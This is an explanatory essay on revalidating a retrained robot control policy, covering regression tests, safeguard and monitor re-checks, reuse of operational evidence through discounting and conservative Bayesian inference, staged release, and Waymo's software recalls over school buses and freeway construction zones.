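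A policy is harder to retest than a perception network because its motions determine what the cameras record next. Recordings of P1's deliveries can't show how P2 would have completed them. *Learning to Compose* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly improves a robot's control programs, using recorded observations to recheck perception but requiring new runs to check a change in motion.

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) propose to reduce retesting by freezing part of the network, retraining the rest, and reassessing only what the retraining could have affected. They say current practice would require a complete reassessment after retraining, because even a small change in the data may affect a model in ways nobody can predict. They have not yet tested the proposal in an experiment.

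Freezing part of a network preserves some evidence from earlier tests. If the makers froze the layers of P1 that process images, tests of whether those layers distinguish a hand from a mug would still count. But the later layers turn the output of the frozen ones into motions, and retraining them could alter any motion. When Garg and colleagues fine-tuned a policy to stack blocks, it lost most of its ability to do ten other tasks.

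Version 2's makers can therefore tell that the update changed the policy, but not which of the policy's behaviours it changed. They don't need to retest the gripper's strength, but they do need to test P2 with every cup weight, route and lighting level in the safety claim, even though they only meant to change where it sets cups down. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly accepts targeted tests for minor changes but says that a change in core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the system.

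Complete re-evaluation may be too slow to be practical. Even testing the policy and the limiter separately would take about two months, so makers who released a new policy every month would never finish testing. Statistical analysis is needed to work out how much P1's results can shorten P2's trials.

The makers can at least use targeted tests to decide whether a longer evaluation is worthwhile. They might spend a day testing cup placement and the tasks most similar to it. If P2 fails, they can reject it without running two months of trials.

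### What independent limits can save

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* bases its first level of trustworthiness on emergency stopping and independent limits on position, speed, force, energy and workspace. Some evidence about these limits remains valid under a new policy because it never depended on the old one. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, which helps explain why. A guarantee that covers every possible command also covers P2's, but a measured failure rate applies only to the policy that was tested.

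Suppose the electronics in version 1's wheels cap its speed at 1 m/s. The unloaded base can stop within 0.45 m from that speed, whatever the policy commands, so the makers don't need to measure that distance again for P2. Similarly, a force limit caps how hard the arm can press on someone's hand, and a barrier that keeps customers out of the robot's area removes the need to test how P2 moves around them.

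Each limit depends on its own assumptions, which a new policy can break. Suppose P1 always carried the cup directly above the base, but P2 holds it 30 cm in front. The scanner measures distance from the base, so when it detects a person 1.5 m away, the hot cup may be only 1.2 m from that person. The scanner and brakes still perform as assessed, but the assessment assumed that nothing extended beyond the base. The makers could add an independent position limit that keeps the cup above the base whenever the wheels are turning. They would then not have to recheck this assumption for each new policy, but they would have to recheck it if they fitted a longer gripper.

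A force limit also does nothing to prevent scalds. The makers would still need the trials that measure how often P2 tilts a cup.

### Building tests from past failures

A regression suite is a set of tests that developers repeat after every change. The makers would include a test for each kind of failure they had seen in version 1, such as setting a cup down near an edge or reaching for the wrong end of the counter. Repeating these tests is an easy way to catch an old fault that has returned.

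However, a suite built only from P1's failures cannot find negative flips, which are cases that P1 handled correctly and P2 gets wrong. The makers also need a broad sample of deliveries that P1 completed safely. *Learning to Compose* limits the losses allowed in paired comparisons between the old and new versions. People then inspect both the new failures and the new successes before accepting a change. Inspecting P2's new successes could reveal that it now places cups well but reaches across customers to do so.

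Tests also lose value once developers train on them. If the 300 new demonstrations use the same tables and cup positions as the test suite, P2 may pass by reproducing the demonstrations. The makers should withhold some variants of each failure from the people who train the policy.

Choosing between candidates can bias the results even if nobody trains on the suite. Suppose the makers train ten unsafe policies, each of which has a 20% chance of passing the suite by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

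1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

If the makers test many candidate policies and release one that passes, it may have passed only because they tried so many. *Learning to Compose* treats the results used to select a candidate as evidence for accepting it, not as an independent audit. To support the safety claim, the makers would need new tests that they did not use to select the policy.

A suite can also become stale when the canteen replaces its cups. The suite might keep testing a shape that no customer uses and contain no examples of the new one. The makers should record why each test exists, so that they can retire it when the hazard disappears and restore it if the old cups return.

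### Retesting the policy with its safeguards

A monitor that worked well with P1 may be useless with P2. Suppose the makers had added a monitor that stops the robot when successive motion proposals differ by more than 5 cm. P1's proposals usually differed by less than 4 cm in safe deliveries and by more than 6 cm in dangerous ones. If P2 moves more smoothly, its proposals might differ by 1 cm in safe deliveries and 3 cm in dangerous ones, so the monitor would never stop the robot.

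The makers could fix this by measuring P2's behaviour and choosing a new threshold, perhaps 2 cm. They should test the threshold on trials that were not used to set it. The gate that Jang and colleagues built to detect missing instructions also needs a new threshold, set and tested in the same way, because its threshold comes from each policy's own random variation.

Picardi and colleagues recommend deriving monitors from the assumptions in the safety case. For example, if developers trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, a monitor should detect voices that don't sound adult. Retraining can change these assumptions, so they propose updating existing monitors and adding new ones where necessary. They also describe comparing the outputs of models that process different camera channels. If one model normally agrees with the others 98% of the time, a lower rate might indicate unfamiliar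 conditions. Retraining that model may change its normal rate, so developers would have to measure it again.

Version 1 also relies on R1 to watch deliveries through the cameras. R1 may recognise P1's typical failed grasp, in which the cup stays on the counter, but not a new failure in which P2 lifts the cup by its rim. The makers therefore need to test R1 on P2's failures, including some they stage.

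The wrist limiter can behave as before and still work badly with the new policy. After the limiter levels a cup, P1 might continue the delivery, while P2 might tilt the cup again and start a rocking motion that spills the tea. Bench tests of the limiter alone wouldn't reveal this. The makers should also count how often the limiter corrects P2, since *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists frequent filter activation as a possible sign of a shrinking safety margin.

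The controlled stop is the robot's fallback. If P2 holds cups more loosely, one might slip during a stop that was gentle enough for P1. The makers can test this by triggering stops at many points in a delivery. They also have to check how P2 resumes, because its training data may not include half-finished deliveries that start from a standstill.

### Release, restrict or reject?

Developers should set the tests and acceptance criteria before they see any results. *Know Your Body* (2026), which describes a robot that revises its own model of how its body moves, freezes the old and new models and the acceptance criteria before validation. The tests cover both new conditions and conditions that the old model already handled. An interrupted or rejected attempt still counts as one of the planned trials, so the developers can't improve the results by rerunning trials that went badly.

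The table applies these steps to version 2, with illustrative results.

| Change | Affected claim or assumption | Repeated check | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | The policy commands a dangerous tilt near a person about once in 500 deliveries | New trials with every cup weight, route and lighting level | Restrict: P2 passes with fuller cups but tilts nearly empty ones too often |
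| Kinds of motion commanded | The limiter fails on at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands | Compare P2's dangerous commands with those in the bench tests, and bench-test any new kinds | Accept for cups heavy enough to switch on the limiter |
| Scaling table | Each output produces the intended motion | Send known outputs to the controller and measure the motions | Accept: the measured speeds match |
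| Carrying position | Nothing extends beyond the base while it moves | Measure the cup's position throughout the trials | Accept: the cup stays above the base |
| Kinds of failure | R1 notices a failed grasp and ends the errand | Test R1 on real and staged failures by P2 | Accept: R1 meets the limit set in advance |
| Grip and timing | The controlled stop keeps the tea in the cup | Trigger stops throughout P2's deliveries, then resume | Accept: no spills in the planned trials |
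| None in the base or stop button | Braking and the stop button work as measured | Confirm part and software versions, and make one short braking test | Reuse the old measurements |

The makers could reject P2 and retrain it, but a restriction may be quicker. Picardi and colleagues note that new operating restrictions can sometimes keep a safety case valid without changing the model. The makers could check that a cup containing 150 ml is heavy enough to switch on the limiter, then require every cup to contain at least that much. The safety claim would then cover cups containing 150 to 300 ml and depend on staff filling them properly. A scale at the counter could check the weight without relying on an employee's judgement.

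Version 1 has the same weight gauge, so the makers should consider applying the new restriction to it immediately, even if they never release version 2.

Gao and colleagues distinguish releasing a policy from activating it on a robot. After approving version 2, the makers should install it between deliveries and confirm that the robot's configuration matches the record. They should keep version 1's complete configuration, including its scaling table, in case they need to revert. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests a phased rollout because the full effects of a change to a learned component are hard to determine. It says developers must also check how robots running different versions interact.

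### When a robot learns during use

These steps depend on P2 not changing after the makers start testing it. With online learning, a robot updates its weights while it works, so there may be no finished version to check. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that online learning can improve performance while weakening constraints that developers have already validated.

The statistics also become difficult to interpret. The 3/n limit on the injury rate assumes that every delivery has the same probability of injury. If P2 changed after every delivery, 300,000 deliveries without an injury would have tested 300,000 slightly different policies once each. The next policy might closely resemble the last one, but the makers would need evidence that the small changes never added up to a dangerous one. Picardi and colleagues consider only offline retraining and say they do not yet have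 a strategy for partially reassessing models that learn incrementally.

The makers could instead let a copy of P2 learn while the robot continues to use the original. At intervals, they would freeze the copy, test it and decide whether to install it. *Know Your Body* follows a similar procedure, in which a revised model becomes available only between episodes, and an episode that pauses and resumes keeps the model it began with. Version 2 would therefore never switch policies while carrying a cup.

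Testing would still limit how often the robot could learn something new. The test cell could run about 6,000 deliveries in a week, during which a policy as good as P1 would command about 12 dangerous tilts. The makers would notice if a new policy commanded 120, but they could not check the injury limit directly in that time.

R1's notes about where customers sit need similar control. The makers could save a fixed copy of the notes with each release, or erase them every evening.

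## How much of the old evidence still counts for the new version?

With P2 frozen, the makers can start counting its deliveries. Version 2 starts with no record, but version 1 may have a long one. Suppose 500 similar canteens, each with its own safety claim, have used version 1 for a year. At 8 hours a day and 250 days a year, that is 1,000,000 hours in which the robots injured nobody. Suppose also that version 2 has worked for 10,000 hours without an injury.

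The safety claim is fewer than 1 injury per 100,000 deliveries. At 25 deliveries an hour, that limit is 1 injury per 4,000 hours, or 2.5 per 10,000 hours. Whether the makers can say that version 2 meets it depends on how they use version 1's hours as evidence.

### Discard, pool or discount

After a clean run, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate is about 3 divided by the length of the run.

| What the makers do with version 1's record | Hours counted | Upper limit for version 2, per hour |
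|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Count each old hour as a tenth of a new one | 110,000 | 2.7 in 100,000 |
| Pool it with the new record | 1,010,000 | 3 in a million |

Version 2 narrowly misses the limit and needs another 2,000 clean hours if the makers discard the old record, but it beats the limit by a factor of more than eighty if they pool the old and new records.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* supports discarding the old evidence, since it says that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. The definition of risk used by He and colleagues gives another reason, because it averages over the situations a robot meets, and the robot's own behaviour partly determines how often each one arises. If P2 sets cups down nearer the middle of the table, customers will lean further over to reach them, perhaps while the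 arm is still there. Version 1's million hours would contain few such situations.

Discarding all the old evidence is wasteful, though, because the update didn't change the brakes, the scanner or the canteens. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises current practice for treating old evidence as all or nothing. Pooling the old evidence with the new gives the old too much weight, because it assumes that both versions have the same injury rate, which is what the makers are trying to find out.

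Discounting looks like a sensible compromise. If each old hour counts as a fraction w of a new one, the upper limit is:

3 / (1,000,000w + 10,000)

The clean hours don't determine w. It is an assumption about how similar the two versions are, and it needs its own justification. Even a small weight can determine whether version 2 meets its limit. At 1/500, the old record adds 2,000 hours, which is just enough.

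A wrong weight also makes the stated confidence false. Suppose version 2's true rate is one injury per 10,000 hours. It has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 hours without an injury. If it does, makers who use a weight of one tenth would announce a "95%" limit of 2.7 injuries per 100,000 hours, about a quarter of the true rate.

The weight given to the old hours should also depend on the hazard, because they are good evidence about the brakes but poor evidence about how P2 holds a cup.

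### Stating beliefs instead of choosing a weight

Bayesian inference is another way to use the old record. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. When there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few engineers could justify a complete one.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this target". It then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the least favourable result.

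Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to driverless cars. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the death rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a limit p is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

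The formula places all of the assessor's doubt at the limit, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of that rate. An assessor with 90% prior confidence then needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, while one with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million. RAND calculated 275 million.

For an updated car, the assessor adds φ, their confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The least favourable prior then has three possibilities.

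| Possibility | Probability before testing |
|---|---|
| Both versions meet the engineering goal | θ + φ − 1 |
| Both versions are at the unacceptable limit | 1 − θ |
| The old version is almost perfect and the new one is at the limit | 1 − φ |

Fatality-free miles with the old version make it unlikely that both versions are bad, because a bad old version would probably have caused a death by now. But only testing the new version can reduce the doubt that the update made a good car worse.

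Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor started with strong confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse.

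Beyond a certain point, more clean miles with the old version can increase the number of clean miles the new version needs. An extremely long clean record is evidence that the old version is almost perfect, and under the least favourable prior, that is also the case in which the update made the system less safe.

Version 2's makers could use the same formula. Suppose they had been 90% confident from the start that version 1 would injure someone less than once in a million hours, which is a bold assumption for a canteen robot. After version 1 ran for a million hours without an injury, the new hours required for version 2 would depend on how confident they were that it was no worse. It would need none at 99% confidence, about 7,500 at 90%, and about 10,800 at 80%. Version 2's 10,000 hours would therefore be enough at 90% confidence but not at 80%.

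### What the beliefs do and don't guarantee

The method guarantees that no prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs would give a lower confidence, but that confidence may still be too high if the beliefs are wrong. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate for each version and independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor doubts that the trials are independent, a long enough run without failures starts to lower confidence instead of raising it.

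How much the old evidence counts also depends on how detailed the records are. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that logs that count a safety monitor's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A log of version 1's scanner would have the same fault if it counted needless stops and undetected people together.

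Some industries already rely on the idea that a new system is no worse than the old one. American regulators can clear a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, expressed this idea as a probability and found that it supports less than people might expect.

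If an old system is known to fail once in 1,000 uses and an assessor is 90% confident that its replacement is no worse, the replacement's expected failure rate could still be about 1 in 10, because the other 10% of the assessor's belief allows for a system that always fails. A few tests without a failure remove most of the doubt about such extreme cases. In a similar example, where the assessor also has slight doubts about the old system, 10 such tests reduce the worst-case expected failure rate from 11% to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. Further tests can't bring it below 0.1%, the failure rate the assessor was confident the old system did not exceed.

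Littlewood and colleagues also warn against the seemingly cautious shortcut of using knowledge of the old system as the prior for the new one. This can be too optimistic even if the new system is certain to be no worse. Suppose version 1 might injure someone in 1 delivery out of 100, and the update would reduce that rate to 1 in 10,000. A thousand deliveries without an injury would almost rule out the first rate but would be only weak evidence against the second, so testing could miss the danger that remained after the update.

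In one example, after 100,000 tests without a failure, the shortcut gives an expected failure rate of about 9 in a million, while the conservative method gives 26 in a million.

### Testing both versions on the same cases

A belief such as "90% confident that version 2 is no worse" needs evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a driverless car moving from winter to summer driving. Difficult conditions make up 14% of its winter scenarios and 9% of its summer ones, and they use this difference to support 90% confidence that summer is no worse. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of further winter driving levels off. But the car's software stays the same, and they leave updates to future work. For P2, the makers have no equivalent of these weather statistics.

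Engineers can compare the old and new policies directly by giving both the same cases. In a simulator, each pair of runs can start from the same scene with the same random numbers. In a test cell, engineers can mark where the cup and table go, and alternate the policies so that one doesn't get all the trials with hot motors. The two runs still diverge after the first motion.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, ignores the cases where both versions succeed or both fail. If the versions were equally good, each case that changed would be as likely to have improved as to have got worse, like a coin toss. If an update fixes b cases and breaks c, the test calculates:

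(b − c)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. In the earlier example, where an update fixed 300 deliveries and broke 200, the result is 100²/500, or 20, which would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 comparisons. The update almost certainly improved the success rate on this mix of cases.

Like the negative-flip rate, the test doesn't account for severity, so the result would be 20 whether the 200 broken deliveries were all harmless or all dangerous. A statistically significant average gain therefore doesn't show that the update made the robot safer.

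The makers could run the test again on dangerous tilts alone. Suppose P1 tilts a cup dangerously in 20 of the 10,000 cases, and P2 avoids 12 of those tilts but adds 18 new ones, for a total of 26. The result is 6²/30, or 1.2, so the increase is not statistically significant. P2 could still be worse, because with so few changed cases, the true rate of dangerous tilts could have fallen somewhat or risen by as much as about 80%.

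A better rule would state in advance how large an increase the makers would tolerate, then require enough trials to rule out anything larger. People would still have to look at each new dangerous tilt, because pouring tea into the customer's lap is more serious than pouring it away from her. Even a good result would support the belief about version 2 only for the kinds of case tested.

### Updates that provably keep a property

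Another approach restricts the update in advance. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a region around a model's current weights and certify that every model inside it keeps a stated property, such as at least 90% accuracy on an old task. Developers can then train on any new data by any method. If the result falls outside the region, they move it back to the nearest point inside.

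The simplest region is a box that gives each weight its own permitted range. If a weight may lie between 0.42 and 0.47 and training pushes it to 0.50, the developers set it to 0.47. To certify the box, software runs the network's calculations with each weight's whole range instead of a single value and works out the worst output those ranges could produce. An optimisation method then makes the box as large as it can without breaking the property, so that the model has room to learn.

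The property has to hold in use as well as on a finite set of test cases. For an error rate, the method therefore requires:

worst error rate on the test cases + √(ln(1/β) / 2N) ≤ permitted error rate

N is the number of independent test cases, and β is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. With 10,000 cases and β at 5%, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points. Shrinking the margin to version 1's limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 15 billion cases. Under the simpler 3/n rule, 300,000 cases would be enough, but only if the makers could prove that every model in the box passed all of them.

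The researchers certified a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They also tested a larger image classifier and several language models, but updated only a final layer in those. The method generally preserved old skills about as well as methods without a proof, and the certified minimum accuracy was often high enough to be useful.

Preserving an old skill can limit how well a model learns a new one. In one experiment with digits, the updated model scored only 20% on its second task. The score rose to 73% when the researchers froze 82.5% of the weights and used a sample of the second task's data to choose which ones to leave free.

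These experiments did not test anything close to a full robot policy. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that their calculated ranges become looser as networks get deeper and wider, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. Their tasks also use a fixed set of inputs, so such a certificate would not cover the new camera images that P2's motions produce. The method might work sooner for a smaller part of the robot, such as a final layer that distinguishes hands from mugs.

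### Running the new version in shadow

In shadow running, the new version receives live sensor data and calculates what it would do, but the old version keeps control of the robot. The makers could run P2 this way in all 500 canteens without exposing customers to its motions. They would see what it proposed to do with real tables, lighting and lunchtime crowds. If P2 proposed tipping a full cup, they would know before it handled one.

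The comparison is reliable only for single steps, because P1's motions determine what the cameras record next. P2's choices never affect its later inputs, so the comparison doesn't detect errors that would compound over a whole delivery.

Shadow running also cannot show how people would have responded to P2. Suppose a customer reaches for the sugar, and P1 waits while P2 proposes to keep going. The log records a safe delivery by P1. If P2 had been in control, the customer might have pulled her hand back or might not have noticed the cup. Neither happened, so no amount of logging can show which was more likely.

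Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with a monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Recordings of what happened next can show whether a decision was right only if neither that decision nor a later intervention changed the events needed to judge it. Otherwise, engineers have to simulate what would have happened. If that includes how other road users would have reacted, the answer depends on how the simulation models them.

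Shadow running is therefore better for testing perception than for testing actions. The makers can check whether P2's software detected the customer's hand, because the hand was there whichever policy was in control. He et al. similarly distinguish conditions that hardly depend on the robot, such as the weather, from those that respond to it. For the second kind, they suggest assuming the worst behaviour reasonably possible. The makers could do this by replaying the sugar scene in a simulator with a customer who never moves her hand.

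### Releasing in stages

P2 eventually has to control a robot near people. In a staged release, the makers install it on a few robots first and add more only if the results meet criteria they set in advance.

A small first stage proves little about the injury rate. If 10 robots work for 100 hours each without hurting anyone, the upper limit on the injury rate is 3 per 1,000 hours, which is 12 times the limit in the safety claim. A version that injured someone every 1,000 hours on average would pass this stage 37% of the time. If the makers then installed it on all 500 robots, each working 40 hours a week, it would injure about 20 people in the first week.

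*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to decide how quickly a fleet can grow. The method calculates a "confidence horizon", which is how much longer the fleet can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted level. Each period of safe operation extends the horizon, but a growing fleet accumulates hours faster, so it reaches the horizon sooner than a fleet of constant size.

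A simplified calculation shows why the stages should grow gradually. Suppose the makers are 90% confident from earlier tests that version 2 will practically never injure anyone, but have no idea how dangerous it is if they are wrong. The worst case for the next stage is a version safe enough to have passed the first 1,000 hours but dangerous enough to injure someone soon afterwards.

| Next stage after 1,000 clean hours | Most troublesome injury rate | Highest chance of an injury in the next stage |
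|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | About 1 in 1,400 hours | 2.6% |
| 20,000 hours | About 1 in 6,600 hours | 8% |

Without the first stage, the chance could have been as high as 10%. A thousand hours without an incident therefore make the next thousand much safer to attempt, but they are a weak reason to put version 2 on every robot.

Both figures depend on the initial 90%, which the first stage can't establish. If the makers had only the 1,000 injury-free hours to go on and took the upper limit of 3 in 1,000 as the true rate, the chance of an injury would pass 10% after 35 more hours across the whole fleet. To avoid testing version 2 on customers, they need good reasons to think it safe before any customer encounters it.

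A stopping rule can count events that are more frequent than injuries, such as dangerous tilts. In 1,000 hours the ten robots would make 25,000 deliveries, and a policy as good as P1 would command about 50 dangerous tilts. The rule could be to revert to version 1 if the makers count more than 75. A policy no worse than P1 would trigger this rule in less than 0.1% of such stages, and a policy with twice P1's rate would trigger it in about 99%.

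Bishop and colleagues point out that it is hard to know how such early indicators relate to actual harm. P2 could command fewer dangerous tilts than P1 and still hurt more people, if those tilts happened mostly with the nearly empty cups that don't switch on the wrist limiter. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue against basing safety claims for driverless cars on a falling rate of human takeovers.

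The makers should also stop the release after any injury, even though this will sometimes halt an acceptable version. A robot exactly at the limit of 1 injury per 4,000 hours has a 22% chance of injuring someone in the first 1,000 hours. The makers would have to investigate before continuing and couldn't dismiss the injury as bad luck just because the limit allowed for it.

The choice of canteens matters as much as the number of hours. If the makers start with ten quiet canteens, they protect customers but learn little about lunchtime crowds. A later stage has to include busy canteens, and the makers should count the hours from that stage separately.

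## What happened when Waymo fixed its robotaxis by software update?

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, faces the same problem on public roads. It owns several thousand robotaxis, updates their software in stages, and must report safety defects to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Outsiders can therefore date a fault, its fix and what happened afterwards.

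One of Waymo's faults involved stopped school buses, and another involved closed freeway lanes. Each time, Waymo updated all the affected cars, but robotaxis later made much the same mistake again. Waymo issued recalls for both faults. In a software recall, the company formally reports a defect and installs a new version, often while the cars stay in service.

### How an update made cars drive past school buses

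American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the arm had folded back. Waymo's monitoring found the event, which the company later identified as the first known case of the fault.

Waymo explains the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to stop them blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly register that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the path. According to the filing, this behaviour appeared only with the August release.

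The August update caused negative flips through a feature that was itself sound. A change impact analysis could have predicted the fault only by connecting the new prediction method to the priority-vehicle features, and those features to school buses. A gradual rollout didn't reveal the fault in time either. Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September, about a week before the first known event. The first few cars to run a new version may meet very few stopped school buses.

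| Date in 2025 | What Waymo did |
|---|---|
| October | Engineers investigated a rise in school-bus passes and found the cause |
| 30 October | Its Field Safety Committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | It installed the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles |

After the fix, a car no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. The same release included other improvements around school buses.

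Waymo has published little evidence that the fix worked. The filing mentions "successful validation" but gives no test results. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the updates made the cars better than human drivers in this area. The Safety Board had looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the filing gives neither the human rate nor Waymo's.

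### What happened after the school-bus fix

Austin's school district told reporters that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the fix was complete. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) also reports that Waymo refused the district's request to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Atlanta's schools knew of six illegal passes of school buses.

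BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* says that Austin officials listed at least five passes after Waymo had told them about a fix. The rollout took almost two weeks, so some of those cars may not have received the update yet. In its filing, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, the last from 14 November. The other passes may have had different causes.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA announced the query on 9 November, but Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* says it began on 6 November.

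The fix could have helped a great deal and still have been inadequate. Most incidents came after it, but the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix includes about nine months of school. Suppose there were 10 incidents before the fix and 11 after it. The monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to about 1.2, a drop of about three quarters.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and some events, including the first known case of the fault, did not lead to citations.

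A better measure would be the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a December letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked how many such encounters each car had had, along with test results and the software version before and after every relevant change. With those records, engineers could check whether the later passes came from the old fault, a different fault that was already present, or something in a newer release. NHTSA's query is meant to find the causes, so it is too early to conclude that the November fix failed to remove the original fault or introduced another.

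### Closed freeway lanes in spring 2026

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron) quotes Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann as saying that freeway collisions are more severe because of the higher speeds, and that construction and police activity can differ there. The cars had entered a new operating domain, and experience on city streets was only partial evidence about it.

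*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes 13 incidents in the spring in which its cars entered closed roads. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the fleet better at recognising and responding to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The software had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. One passenger, Elliot Slade, says in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that his car sped up among construction signs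 and flashing lights.

On 8 June, the Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that had Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a driver. Waymo installed the new software between 16 and 29 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

The remedy had several parts:

- better recognition of freeway construction zones
- higher priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards
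- a lower speed, and a better response to emergency vehicles, when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone
- operational changes to identify planned closures and to let remote staff help a car that has entered one

The slower speed helps only if the car detects the zone. Version 1's wrist limiter has the same weakness with nearly empty cups. Information about planned closures doesn't depend on the car recognising cones, but it can't cover a closure that nobody has reported. The filing lists these changes without giving test results, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

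### The closures that followed the update

Cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the filing for recall 26E086 lists eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed the scope of its freeway operations on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then intervened. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes two incidents that the DMV cited. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. If the DMV's date is right, the Burlingame incident falls within the period of the first eight incidents and is separate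 from the one involving three cars on 9 November.

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". According to the DMV's statement in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the November incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

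Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market. On 19 November it filed the new recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a software fix.

The autumn entries may not have had the same cause as those in spring. Even the spring incidents differed from one another, and included missed ramp signs in Phoenix and a wrong choice between hazards in the Bay Area. The November recall also includes cars with a sixth-generation driving system, which the June recall did not. The June remedy may not have covered the incident on Interstate 280. That update improved a car's response to emergency vehicles when it detected a possible construction zone, but police can also slow traffic where there is no construction.

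The timing doesn't settle the matter either. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These similar rates are hard to compare because the fleet had grown by autumn and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. If all entries between 25 June and 30 September were reported, the autumn rate can't have applied all summer, because it would have produced about 27 entries in those 98 days. Perhaps a later release changed the cars' behaviour, or perhaps they drove more freeway miles and met different closures. Outsiders can't tell without knowing the software versions and how many closures the cars encountered.

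### Waymo's reply

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026). Potter says the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. Waymo had earlier claimed 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

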